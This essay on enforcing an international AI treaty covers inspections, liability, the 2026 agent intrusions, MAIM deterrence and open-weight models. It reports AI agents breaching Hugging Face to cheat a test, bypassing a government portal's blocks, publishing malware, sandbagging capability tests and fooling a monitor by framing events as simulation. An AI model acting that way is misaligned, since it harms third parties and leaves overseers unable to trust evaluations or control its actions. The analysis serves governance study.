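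The technical argument is persuasive for known companies, where a large unauthorised project would leave traces in many records. The argument about secrets is weaker, because a government may tolerate spies getting part of what they want, late and at some risk, but refuse to hand over everything at once. A company that opened its records to an American non-profit, and then removed most of the important evidence from the published report, would be unlikely to welcome inspectors from China. An international team that reported only breaches would have a better chance of being admitted. Whoever the inspectors were, they would need accurate chip counts to rule out a secret laboratory elsewhere.

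Inspectors may learn less than they expect from access to the model itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) describes how several properties that let people keep track of what AI systems do are weakening. One model often suspected that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

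When a model suspects it is being tested, an inspector can no longer take good behaviour in the test as strong evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, even though the model may be behaving exactly as it would otherwise. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either on its own initiative or on instruction. A state that wanted to hide a powerful model could give such an instruction. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to a model's parameters and training logs does not solve this problem, so forcing a company to disclose more will not be enough.

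Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest lowering the compute threshold whenever tests show that a model has reached a given level of ability with less computation than before. If models hide their abilities in these tests, the agency's threshold will stay too high. Inspectors should therefore give more weight to evidence from ordinary use, such as what a company's own staff get the model to do, than to their own tests. Anthropic has begun to base some tests on records of real internal work to make them more realistic, though it acknowledges that its ways of measuring whether a model suspects it is being tested are imperfect.

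### Finding a breach in time

An inspection helps only if it finds a breach before the violator has what it wants. If each visit has an independent chance p of finding the breach, the chance that at least one of n visits finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a breach on each visit, they have an 89% chance of finding it in ten monthly visits. But a breakout, meaning a fast move from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability, might take only three months, and in three visits they would have only a 49% chance of catching it. To reach 90% in three visits, they would need a 54% chance of success on each one.

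The IAEA bases its detection timetable on how quickly a state could turn material into a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium. For AI, the time inspectors have depends on how many chips the developer uses. In the table, a developer secretly sets aside H100s in a declared data centre and trains a model to 10²⁴ FLOP at full rated speed, while inspectors visit monthly and have a 20% chance of detecting the breach on each visit.

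| Chips set aside | Time needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 99.5% |
| 38 | 10 months | 89% |
| 128 | 3 months | 49% |
| 1,000 | 12 days | about 8% |

Real training runs are slower than the rated speed, so inspectors would have somewhat longer, but the pattern would be the same. It supports the MIRI draft's strict limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites. At large declared sites, monthly visits would do little to catch a run that lasts days, so inspectors would have to be there permanently or use instruments that record continuously.

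More visits help less if the visits are not independent. Suppose that half of all violators hide their work so well that no visit can find it, while each visit has a 40% chance of catching any other violator. The chance on the first visit is still 20%, but ten visits succeed only about half the time, and further visits add almost nothing. A different kind of evidence would help more. If informants and power records together had a separate 30% chance of exposing a breach each month, the chance of catching a three-month breakout would rise from 49% to 82%.

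Inspectors also need time to confirm what they suspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection can end as late as eight and a half days after notice is given, and the final report may take another 30 days. If governments waited for that report, only the first one or two monthly visits in a three-month breakout could produce a finding before the breakout ended. The chance of a timely finding would be between 20% and 36%. An AI agency would need to issue a preliminary finding within days and correct it later if necessary.

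Inspectors may find a breach, find none, or be unable to tell because the state kept them away from the evidence. The chemical convention requires their report to describe how much access and cooperation they received, which lets other members draw their own conclusions. An AI agency could go further and treat a refusal of access that lasted more than ten days as a breach in itself, even without proof of a banned model or machine. A state could then no longer stall for as long as it needed by arguing over access.

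## Companies, terrorists and other non-state actors

Non-state actors, such as companies, terrorists and smugglers, act without a government's authority and do not sign treaties, so an international agency cannot hold them to one as it can a state. They have little else in common. Companies build most frontier AI and usually want to stay within the law, so governments can license them. Terrorists want to cause harm, and the difficulty of building advanced weapons has probably stopped more of them than any treaty has. Smugglers trade in scarce goods, so governments can look for them at the factories and ports those goods pass through.

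### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds a company through national law. The state promises the agency that nobody on its territory will train a model above a set threshold without permission. Its parliament makes unlicensed training an offence, and a national regulator issues licences with conditions, such as outside testing or a duty to report accidents. A company that breaks a condition can lose its licence. The agency's main job is to check that the regulator issues and enforces licences properly.

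Under the general law of state responsibility, a government is responsible for harm a private company causes abroad only if it directed the company or later adopted the company's conduct as its own. Otherwise, it is responsible for its own failure to take reasonable care. In the classic case, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in the US state of Washington. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible and set limits on the fumes.

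Space law is stricter. The Outer Space Treaty, which Howard adapted for nanotechnology, makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and supervise those activities. A 1972 convention adds that the launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. The satellite belonged to the Soviet state, but the same rule would have applied to a private one.

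An AI treaty would do well to copy the space rule, because a foreign victim can rarely prove what another country's regulator should have noticed. It could also borrow from the nuclear accident conventions, which make a plant's operator pay without proof of fault, even if a supplier made the defective part. The operator must also carry insurance. Victims then know whom to sue, and the insurer has a financial reason to ask about safety. But the conventions let states cap the payments, and no insurer could cover a global catastrophe, so liability mostly makes companies careful about accidents they expect to survive.

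### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI, they were looking for secret information that would help them cheat in the test. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion and told law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity by the agents, after which on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

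Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website on 18 June. Researchers had asked it to look up public spending on medicine, and when a health statistics portal refused some of its requests, it got around the blocks and read non-public files. The portal held no individual patient records. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August but did not tell the Australian authorities until 10 September, 84 days after it happened, in an email to a public mailbox. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that its models "took actions we did not intend".

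Anthropic has described four incidents of its own, all during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue the task.

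Neither governments nor the companies ordered any of this, so a treaty that banned only deliberate attacks would not have covered it. Criminal law has a similar gap, because hacking offences usually require a person who knew that the access was unauthorised. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents* reports that an Australian task force will examine whether anyone broke the law and whether the law suits AI agents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician whom Jose and Thomas quote, thinks governments should try enforcing their existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. That could work where staff saw a warning and let a test continue, but it is less promising where nobody knew what the agent was doing.

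A licence could avoid the question of intent by holding the company responsible for results. It would require the company to keep its agents out of other people's systems and, if it failed, to tell the owner and the regulator within perhaps three days of finding out. OpenAI took 30 days to give notice after it discovered the Australian breach. The licence would also need to require companies to search their records, since the deadline would start only when a company found a breach. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed an incident from January, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

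The Anthropic cases also show why the law should name one responsible party in advance. A partner built the faulty exercises, Anthropic supplied the models and switched off their usual protections against hacking, and third parties suffered the damage. Under a rule like the nuclear one, Anthropic would pay the victims and could then try to recover the money from its partner.

### A voluntary accord and a proposed containment body

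NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* notes that no US federal law specifically governs these models. Instead, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including any unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should assess it independently, and a board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

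These would be sensible conditions for a licence, but without a licence, little happens to a company that ignores them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text leaves open whether it should later become law. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. None of the four layers requires a company to warn the victim of an incident, which was Australia's main complaint.

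The auditors would also need to do more than read a company's own monitoring reports. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on records of its past incidents, one type caught most of the incidents but missed the worst, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. Hughes regarded industry codes as a welcome first step that could allow time for global rules to be developed but could not replace them, and the accord fits that description.

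Two weeks after the accord, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), with 420 signatories, proposed firmer measures. It recommends that organisations keep models with strong hacking abilities disconnected from the internet by default. Governments and experts would set up an international body to develop standards for safely giving such models more access. Companies would have to report containment failures to this body, which would record them and eventually make them public.

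CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports two objections. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the bloc's AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue systems. LeCun's objection barely weakens the proposal, since the letter's signatories also blame poor security practice, and a containment standard is meant to address engineering failures. Virkkunen's objection carries some weight inside the EU, but European law offers little help to an Australian agency breached by an American company's agent.

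The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* predicts that strengthening computer security enough to contain such models reliably will take years, while their abilities grow faster than security improves. A registry could start much sooner and has some political support. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has floated a "technology stability board" that would cover testing, model releases and incident reports.

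The registry is hard to design mainly because the scientists want it to serve both learning and accountability. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence in a lawsuit will disclose as little as it can. Aviation deals with this by separating accident investigations, which look only for causes, from proceedings that assign blame. An AI registry could likewise keep engineers' statements out of court. Victims could still sue using other evidence, and companies that reported nothing could be punished. The registry's standards would also need protection from industry influence. Hughes cites complaints that the international body for food standards consulted corporate representatives far more than public health advocates.

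### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

Companies that want to slow down would each lose ground by acting alone, but coordinating with competitors may break the law. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down in favour of safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

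Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying users. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself but object to rivals agreeing to do so, which they say would give customers less for their money. Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and asked in the essay for the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times version of the same story. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust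 Class Action*. The ruling does not settle whether the companies made an agreement.

The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement to slow development looks thin. Public statements of support do not commit companies to build anything more slowly, and METR found that Anthropic was speeding up during the same months. US courts have also long protected rivals who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition, which should help the signatories of the July statement. But the suit may still frighten company lawyers enough to stop useful conversations about safety.

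National licensing would largely remove this problem. If Congress limited training runs, companies that stayed within the limit would be obeying a statute instead of colluding. An international agency's standard alone would not give them the same protection, because an American court would apply American law. The companies therefore have a selfish reason to want both a treaty and a statute to carry it out.

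### Small groups and mass killing

In 2006 Vandermolen predicted "individual-based arms races" if molecular manufacturing let small groups make weapons that only states could make before. Vandermolen quoted Joy's phrase for this, "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", and noted that some people write computer viruses just for the thrill. The article also described the "fab labs" that MIT researchers were setting up in places such as rural India. These small workshops cost about $26,000 and already let people with little experience make circuit boards and engine sensors. Participants at a symposium the same year, summarised in the Stanley Center's *Future Weapons of Mass Destruction*, also expected scientific knowledge to spread and the facilities for making weapons to become harder to detect.

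The best test of this fear so far is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalyptic war. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, including trained chemists and biologists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and it built its own chemical plant. Its attempts to spread germs and toxins caused no confirmed injuries, partly because the anthrax it used was a harmless vaccine strain. But it also made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed 22 people, including two who died years later, and injured thousands.

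Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks killed far fewer people than its leader, Shoko Asahara, had wanted. The group chose people for loyalty as well as skill, had repeated accidents and never got its sarin plant to work as planned. The sarin used in the Tokyo subway was impure because members had made it in a hurry, expecting a police raid. The police might have stopped the group earlier, since they had found traces of sarin near its compound months before the Tokyo attack.

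Simple arithmetic helps explain why a rich group with scientists could fail. If a plot has n steps that must all work, and each works with probability p, the whole plot works with probability

pⁿ

If a plot has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 3% of the time. If expert advice raised the chance at two of the steps to 90%, the total would rise to about 10%. If something raised all five to 80%, it would be 33%. Even the smaller improvement matters if many groups try. Among twenty such groups, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from 47% to 88%. Real steps are not independent, and very few groups have tried as hard as Aum, so these figures only illustrate how a plot can remain likely to fail even with help on some of its steps.

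Molecular manufacturing would be different because a working nanofactory would handle production, which Aum did worst. A group would need a design and an unrestricted nanofactory. Vandermolen's fear is therefore sound if the technology ever works as its proponents describe, but no technology in laboratories today gives a small group anything like that power.

### How far AI helps them

AI already gives good advice on laboratory problems. In April 2025 researchers from SecureBio, a US non-profit, and other groups reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored higher than 94% of expert virologists on written questions about such problems. Later that year several companies added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the International AI Safety Report of 2026.

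Practical work has proved harder to improve. In summer 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that resembled some of the work done with viruses. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the AI group did slightly better on most individual steps. This is much better evidence than a written test, because the volunteers had to handle real equipment. But the AI group used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than today's, and the volunteers had only weeks, whereas Aum had years. The study shows that good written advice did not quickly make novices competent. It is weaker evidence about what a trained chemist could do with an AI assistant in 2026.

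Computer attacks have no such practical barrier, because the software can carry out the attack as well as give advice. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The AI agents that broke into systems in 2026 had not been asked to attack real targets, so someone who removed the safeguards and did ask could presumably achieve more. The Stanley symposium had suggested that attackers might soon gain more from disrupting a complex society than from killing people directly. For the next few years, AI will probably increase the danger from small groups more by helping them attack hospitals, power grids and payment systems than by helping them make weapons by hand.

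An agency can do only a little about such groups itself, since finding them is the work of police and intelligence services. Its best contribution would be to make sure that every country outlaws what these groups attempt and that their suppliers have to question buyers.

### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

Abdul Qadeer Khan showed how much suppliers matter. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He took designs home and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the 1980s a network around him sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Its middlemen operated from Dubai, and a factory in Malaysia made parts for it. The factory's managers said they did not know what the parts were for. In October 2003 American and allied authorities stopped a ship carrying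 centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

The network exploited differences between countries' laws. Each supplier could sell something that was legal in its own country, and no single export office saw the whole order. Despite years of purchases, Libya had never run a working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in December 2003. It had designs and parts but lacked the skill to put everything together.

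The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. States must not help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. They must make it a crime for such actors to acquire or use these weapons, or to help or finance anyone who tries. They must also guard and account for related materials, police their borders and control exports. A Council committee collects reports from states and matches those that need help with those that can offer it, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone.

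More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have submitted at least one report, but a report only describes a country's laws. Hughes judged in 2007 that most countries had not aligned their domestic rules with agreements of this kind. Countries have made real but uneven progress since then. Many poorer states have laws against biological weapons but lack the laboratories or customs staff to enforce them, and smugglers need only one port with weak controls.

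The resolution's text names only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its "related materials" include equipment and technology for making them, but only items covered by a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list. Hughes reads the resolution more broadly, as covering any emerging technology that people could use to make weapons.

| Item | Does Resolution 1540 reach it? |
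|---|---|
| Nanoparticles that carry a nerve agent or a germ | Yes |
| A device smaller than a cell that does mechanical damage | Doubtful, for the reasons Altmann gave about the chemical and biological conventions |
| A molecular factory | Only if it could make one of the three kinds of weapon and is on a control list |
| An AI model that could help design a biological weapon | Only if it is on a control list |
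| An AI agent that attacks a power grid | No |

States could narrow the gap without a new treaty by adding items to their control lists, much as the United States applied export controls to two Anthropic models in June 2026. But the resolution would still not cover AI that causes harm only through computers. Covering such AI would require a new Security Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto.

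### Supply bottlenecks and open-weight models

Export controls work best where there are few suppliers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. Chip-making is also concentrated. The companies that sell made-to-order DNA are another bottleneck, and many of them check orders for dangerous sequences. Nanotechnology has hardly any such bottlenecks, because scanning tunnelling microscopes are ordinary research equipment.

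Smugglers can get around even a narrow supply bottleneck. Gomes describes a network that used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, before the US Department of Justice broke it up in 2025. At around $31,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, enough for a training run that the MIRI draft would ban. Like Khan's customers, the buyers would still need engineers, but engineers who can use these chips are far more common than people who can build centrifuges.

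Open-weight models weaken these controls because anyone who downloads one bypasses the bottleneck. The developer can neither see how people use the model nor refuse their requests. A downloaded model is also ready to use, unlike the designs and parts that Khan's customers struggled to assemble.

The safeguards built into such a model offer little protection. Gomes cites research showing that users can remove them within minutes, at trivial cost, by training the model a little further. Gomes argues that restrictions on open-weight models are misdirected, because researchers did the same to a closed model whose owner let customers retrain it. Gomes overlooks the fact that a company can close an abuser's account, but nobody can recall a published model. Gomes is right, though, that rules based on the size of a training run miss these changes, which need almost no computing power.

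### The case for openness

Open-weight models also have great benefits. Gomes reports that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those countries offer the chips AI needs. Most other countries cannot train an advanced model, so adapting a published one is their main way to have AI that suits their languages and laws, keeps their data at home and does not depend on a foreign government's permission.

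Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security team used open models of its own to work out what had happened. An organisation under attack may not want to send its secrets to an outside company, least of all the one whose agents are attacking it. Independent researchers can also study open models in ways that the developers of closed models might not allow.

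Gomes mainly argues that a ban without a good alternative drives people to smuggled chips, foreign providers and tools that nobody monitors. That is plausible, and the smuggling case supports it, but a control can be useful even if it drives some users elsewhere. If restrictions keep the most dangerous abilities from most users for a year, defenders can use that time to repair software and improve their detection of disease, although open models currently catch up in less than a year.

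Gomes prefers to leave models open and build safeguards into the hardware, so that chips could show what kind of work they were doing. This might work for large data centres once the new chips are widely used, which would take until the 2030s. It would do little about small models on existing home computers unless governments monitored those computers too. Gomes acknowledges the problems of older hardware and civil liberties.

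A better rule for now would depend on what a model can do. Before a developer published the parameters of a powerful model, independent testers would remove its safeguards, as a hostile user would, and measure how much it helped with mass-casualty weapons or serious computer attacks. The developer could publish the model if it added little to the help people could already get. Otherwise, the developer would offer it only through monitored data centres, with cheap access for poorer countries, until defences were good enough. Most models would pass, including nearly all of the small ones that people adapt for local use. The rule would need China's agreement above all, because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models.

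The same question would arise for molecular manufacturing if someone published the design of a working fabricator. The case for openness would be much weaker there, because an unrestricted nanofactory would also do the practical work that held Aum back. The agency should decide the rule for publishing such designs before any exist.

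## How breaches could be deterred

Licences, export controls and inspections make a breach harder to commit. Deterrence works earlier, by persuading governments or companies that a breach would do them more harm than good. Threats can do this, and so can defences that make the breach pointless.

### The condition for deterrence

Suppose that a state would gain G by breaking an agreement. Other states detect the breach with probability d, respond to a detected breach with probability r, and impose a penalty P if they respond. The threat deters only if

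drP > G

Suppose the gain from a breach, G, is 10 and the penalty, P, is 30. If inspectors detect 90% of breaches but other states respond to only 30% of those, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.3 × 30, or 8.1, which is less than the gain, so a state benefits from cheating. If they respond to half of the detected breaches, the expected penalty rises to 13.5 and cheating leaves the state worse off.

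Better sensors could not solve the problem in the first case, because even perfect detection would raise the expected penalty only to 9. Governments have given good reason to doubt that they would carry out their threats to punish a breach, even with evidence of it. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade.

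A smaller penalty can therefore deter better than a larger one. If P is only 15 but other states respond 90% of the time, the expected penalty is about 12. Mueller adds that governments have no reason to back out of some threats, because carrying them out serves their own interests. The threat to stop selling chips to a country that has just misused its last shipment is probably one of these.

False accusations weaken a threat too. If others would wrongly accuse an honest state with probability f, honesty no longer guarantees safety, and the condition becomes

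(d − f)rP > G

With f at 0.3, the threat that worked before (d at 0.9 and r at 0.5) is worth only 9 and fails.

### When the prize is permanent supremacy

Some leaders believe that whoever first builds superintelligence will dominate everyone else permanently. If that makes G 1,000, then with the same d and r the penalty would have to exceed 2,200, and it is hard to think of one that large short of nuclear war. The winner might also escape punishment, in which case r would fall as G rises. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that built superintelligence in time could prevent the attack meant to stop it.

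Other states could instead try to make the breach fail. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes this "deterrence by denial" from deterrence by punishment. If a response stops the forbidden project with probability q, the cheat risks losing the prize as well as paying the penalty, so the threat works if

dr(P + qG) > G

With G at 1,000 and P at 30, detection and response together would have to be 97% certain, even if every response stopped the project. If a response had only a 90% chance of stopping it (q = 0.9), the threat would fail to deter even if detection and response were both certain. For similar reasons, MIRI doubts that merely delaying a project would deter a state that expected to dominate the world. But it accepts that governments often dislike gambling, so a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter them even when the expected value favoured trying.

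Fear of a shared disaster restrains nuclear powers, but it may not restrain states racing for AI. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike pays only if winning is worth more than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the cost of retaliation and I is the cost of the attack itself. With I at 10 and D at 100, V* is 120 if π is 0.5 and 1,000 if π is 0.1. A more terrible war therefore makes a first strike less attractive. In the AI race the model describes, the loser cannot retaliate, and a state that waits does not make a catastrophe any less likely because its rival carries on. A larger D then deters nobody. This goes too far if each extra racer adds danger of its own, as in the earlier two-state model, but a government can easily persuade itself that its own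 project is the safe one.

The military advantage from general AI may be smaller than leaders think. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Mueller, argues that general AI would not let a state safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from networks. This argument is persuasive for the AI of the next few years but less certain for systems far beyond human ability. Mueller stresses, however, that leaders act on what they believe, and advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AI will do for its military power. Trump has done nearly the opposite by declaring that whoever wins AI wins.

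### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Countries that are behind in AI have a reason to attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that they may expect the United States to use a decisive lead to threaten their survival, and may be tempted to start a conflict to prevent it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed turning this temptation into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

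One argument for deterrence starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them. Its rivals could not rely on promises of good behaviour, and they would also suffer if it lost control of the system, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. Since every government can foresee this, none would try to gain dominance.

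The sabotage would escalate in steps, each giving the rival a chance to back down. A state might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets unconnected with AI. To keep the system stable, states would discuss their red lines, build data centres far from cities, allow some verification and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals could not stop them.

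Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that sabotage is feasible today because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They expect sabotage to be needed only until states can move to a system based on verification.

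The plan depends on several assumptions, which Wildeford and Delaney set out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Superintelligence has to give its builder world domination, China has to prefer the risk of war to American domination, and the United States has to prefer slowing down to fighting China. They doubt the first, because China was only about six months behind in early 2025 and could probably steal a leading model. Khoja and Hendrycks would answer that a gap of months could become very wide once AI systems were doing the research.

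### Red lines, hidden projects and escalation

MAIM's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors with no human involvement. Wildeford and Delaney object that a country could approach this line in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that developers can't easily avoid approaching it, since a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive such an attack would have to be.

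The comparison is weak because AI's growing role in research is much harder to see than a power grid failure. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could not measure precisely how much faster the company was progressing, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, describes how a government could misjudge a rival's progress. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Or it might count chips carefully and miss a better algorithm, much as DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Spying is a poor remedy, because an agent sent to check a rival's progress can also steal its methods. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple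 Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could go to war, each expecting to win.

Uncertainty about how close a rival is to superintelligence makes early strikes tempting. If a government considers domination by its rival five times as bad as the consequences of a strike, it should strike once it sees a 20% chance that the rival is close. Even if its estimates are accurate, four out of five strikes made at that point would hit a project that was not close. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

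The sabotage might also fail. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to the last good copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them, though the analyst admits that this is thin evidence. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

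Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack regardless of official doctrine. But a declared policy of sabotage also gives every developer a reason to hide and disperse its work, which would remove the visibility the policy depends on. Their proposals for verification and regular talks are more useful than the threat of sabotage, and states could adopt them without it.

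### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Despite its similar name, MAIM only slightly resembles mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress towards superintelligence |
| What a state threatens | Retaliation after the weapon is used | Sabotage before the technology is finished |
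| How visible the trigger is | Sensors can detect missiles in flight | Outsiders have to judge work inside laboratories |
| What has to survive | Enough weapons to strike back | The other side's ability to sabotage |
| Whether the response works | Almost certainly | It may only cause a delay |

Mazarr concludes that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. A government whose missiles were safe in submarines could wait to find out whether a warning was false, but under MAIM a government that waits may lose its last chance to act.

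Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of the differences but consider the comparison unhelpful. They say MAIM is closer to American action against Iran's nuclear programme than to the threat of nuclear retaliation, and that it has to work for only some years. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it means that the long nuclear peace gives little reason to expect MAIM to work. The more relevant evidence is the record of attacks on weapons programmes, which is much more mixed.

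### Knowing whom to punish

Before a state can punish a breach or an attack, it must identify who was responsible, a task called attribution. If it does so with probability a, the expected penalty becomes darP. In the earlier example where deterrence worked, with d at 0.9, r at 0.5 and P at 30, setting a to 0.6 brings the expected penalty back down to 8.1.

Mueller thinks no country could bomb American data centres anonymously, but cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might stay secret. Attacks small enough to conceal usually do less damage, which limits the problem. AI could make attackers harder to identify. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced systems to be able to imitate another country's coding style and communications, and they ask whom a victim should punish when the attackers are autonomous programs with no clear operator.

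Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need attribution, since sabotage stops a project no matter who carries it out. They are right about the damage, but sabotage is also meant as a warning. A victim that doesn't know who sent the warning cannot respond to it, and may retaliate against the wrong country.

The agent incidents of 2026 also show how hard it could be to tell an attack from an accident. If an agent like the one that entered an Australian government website had entered a military network during a crisis, the victim would have had to decide within hours whether a foreign government was responsible.

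### Resilience and active shields

Defences reduce the gain from an attack without anyone having to identify the attacker. Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, would rely mainly on them. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would watch foreign projects closely, keep up with them and make its infrastructure much harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar approach, meant neither to win the AI race nor to slow it.

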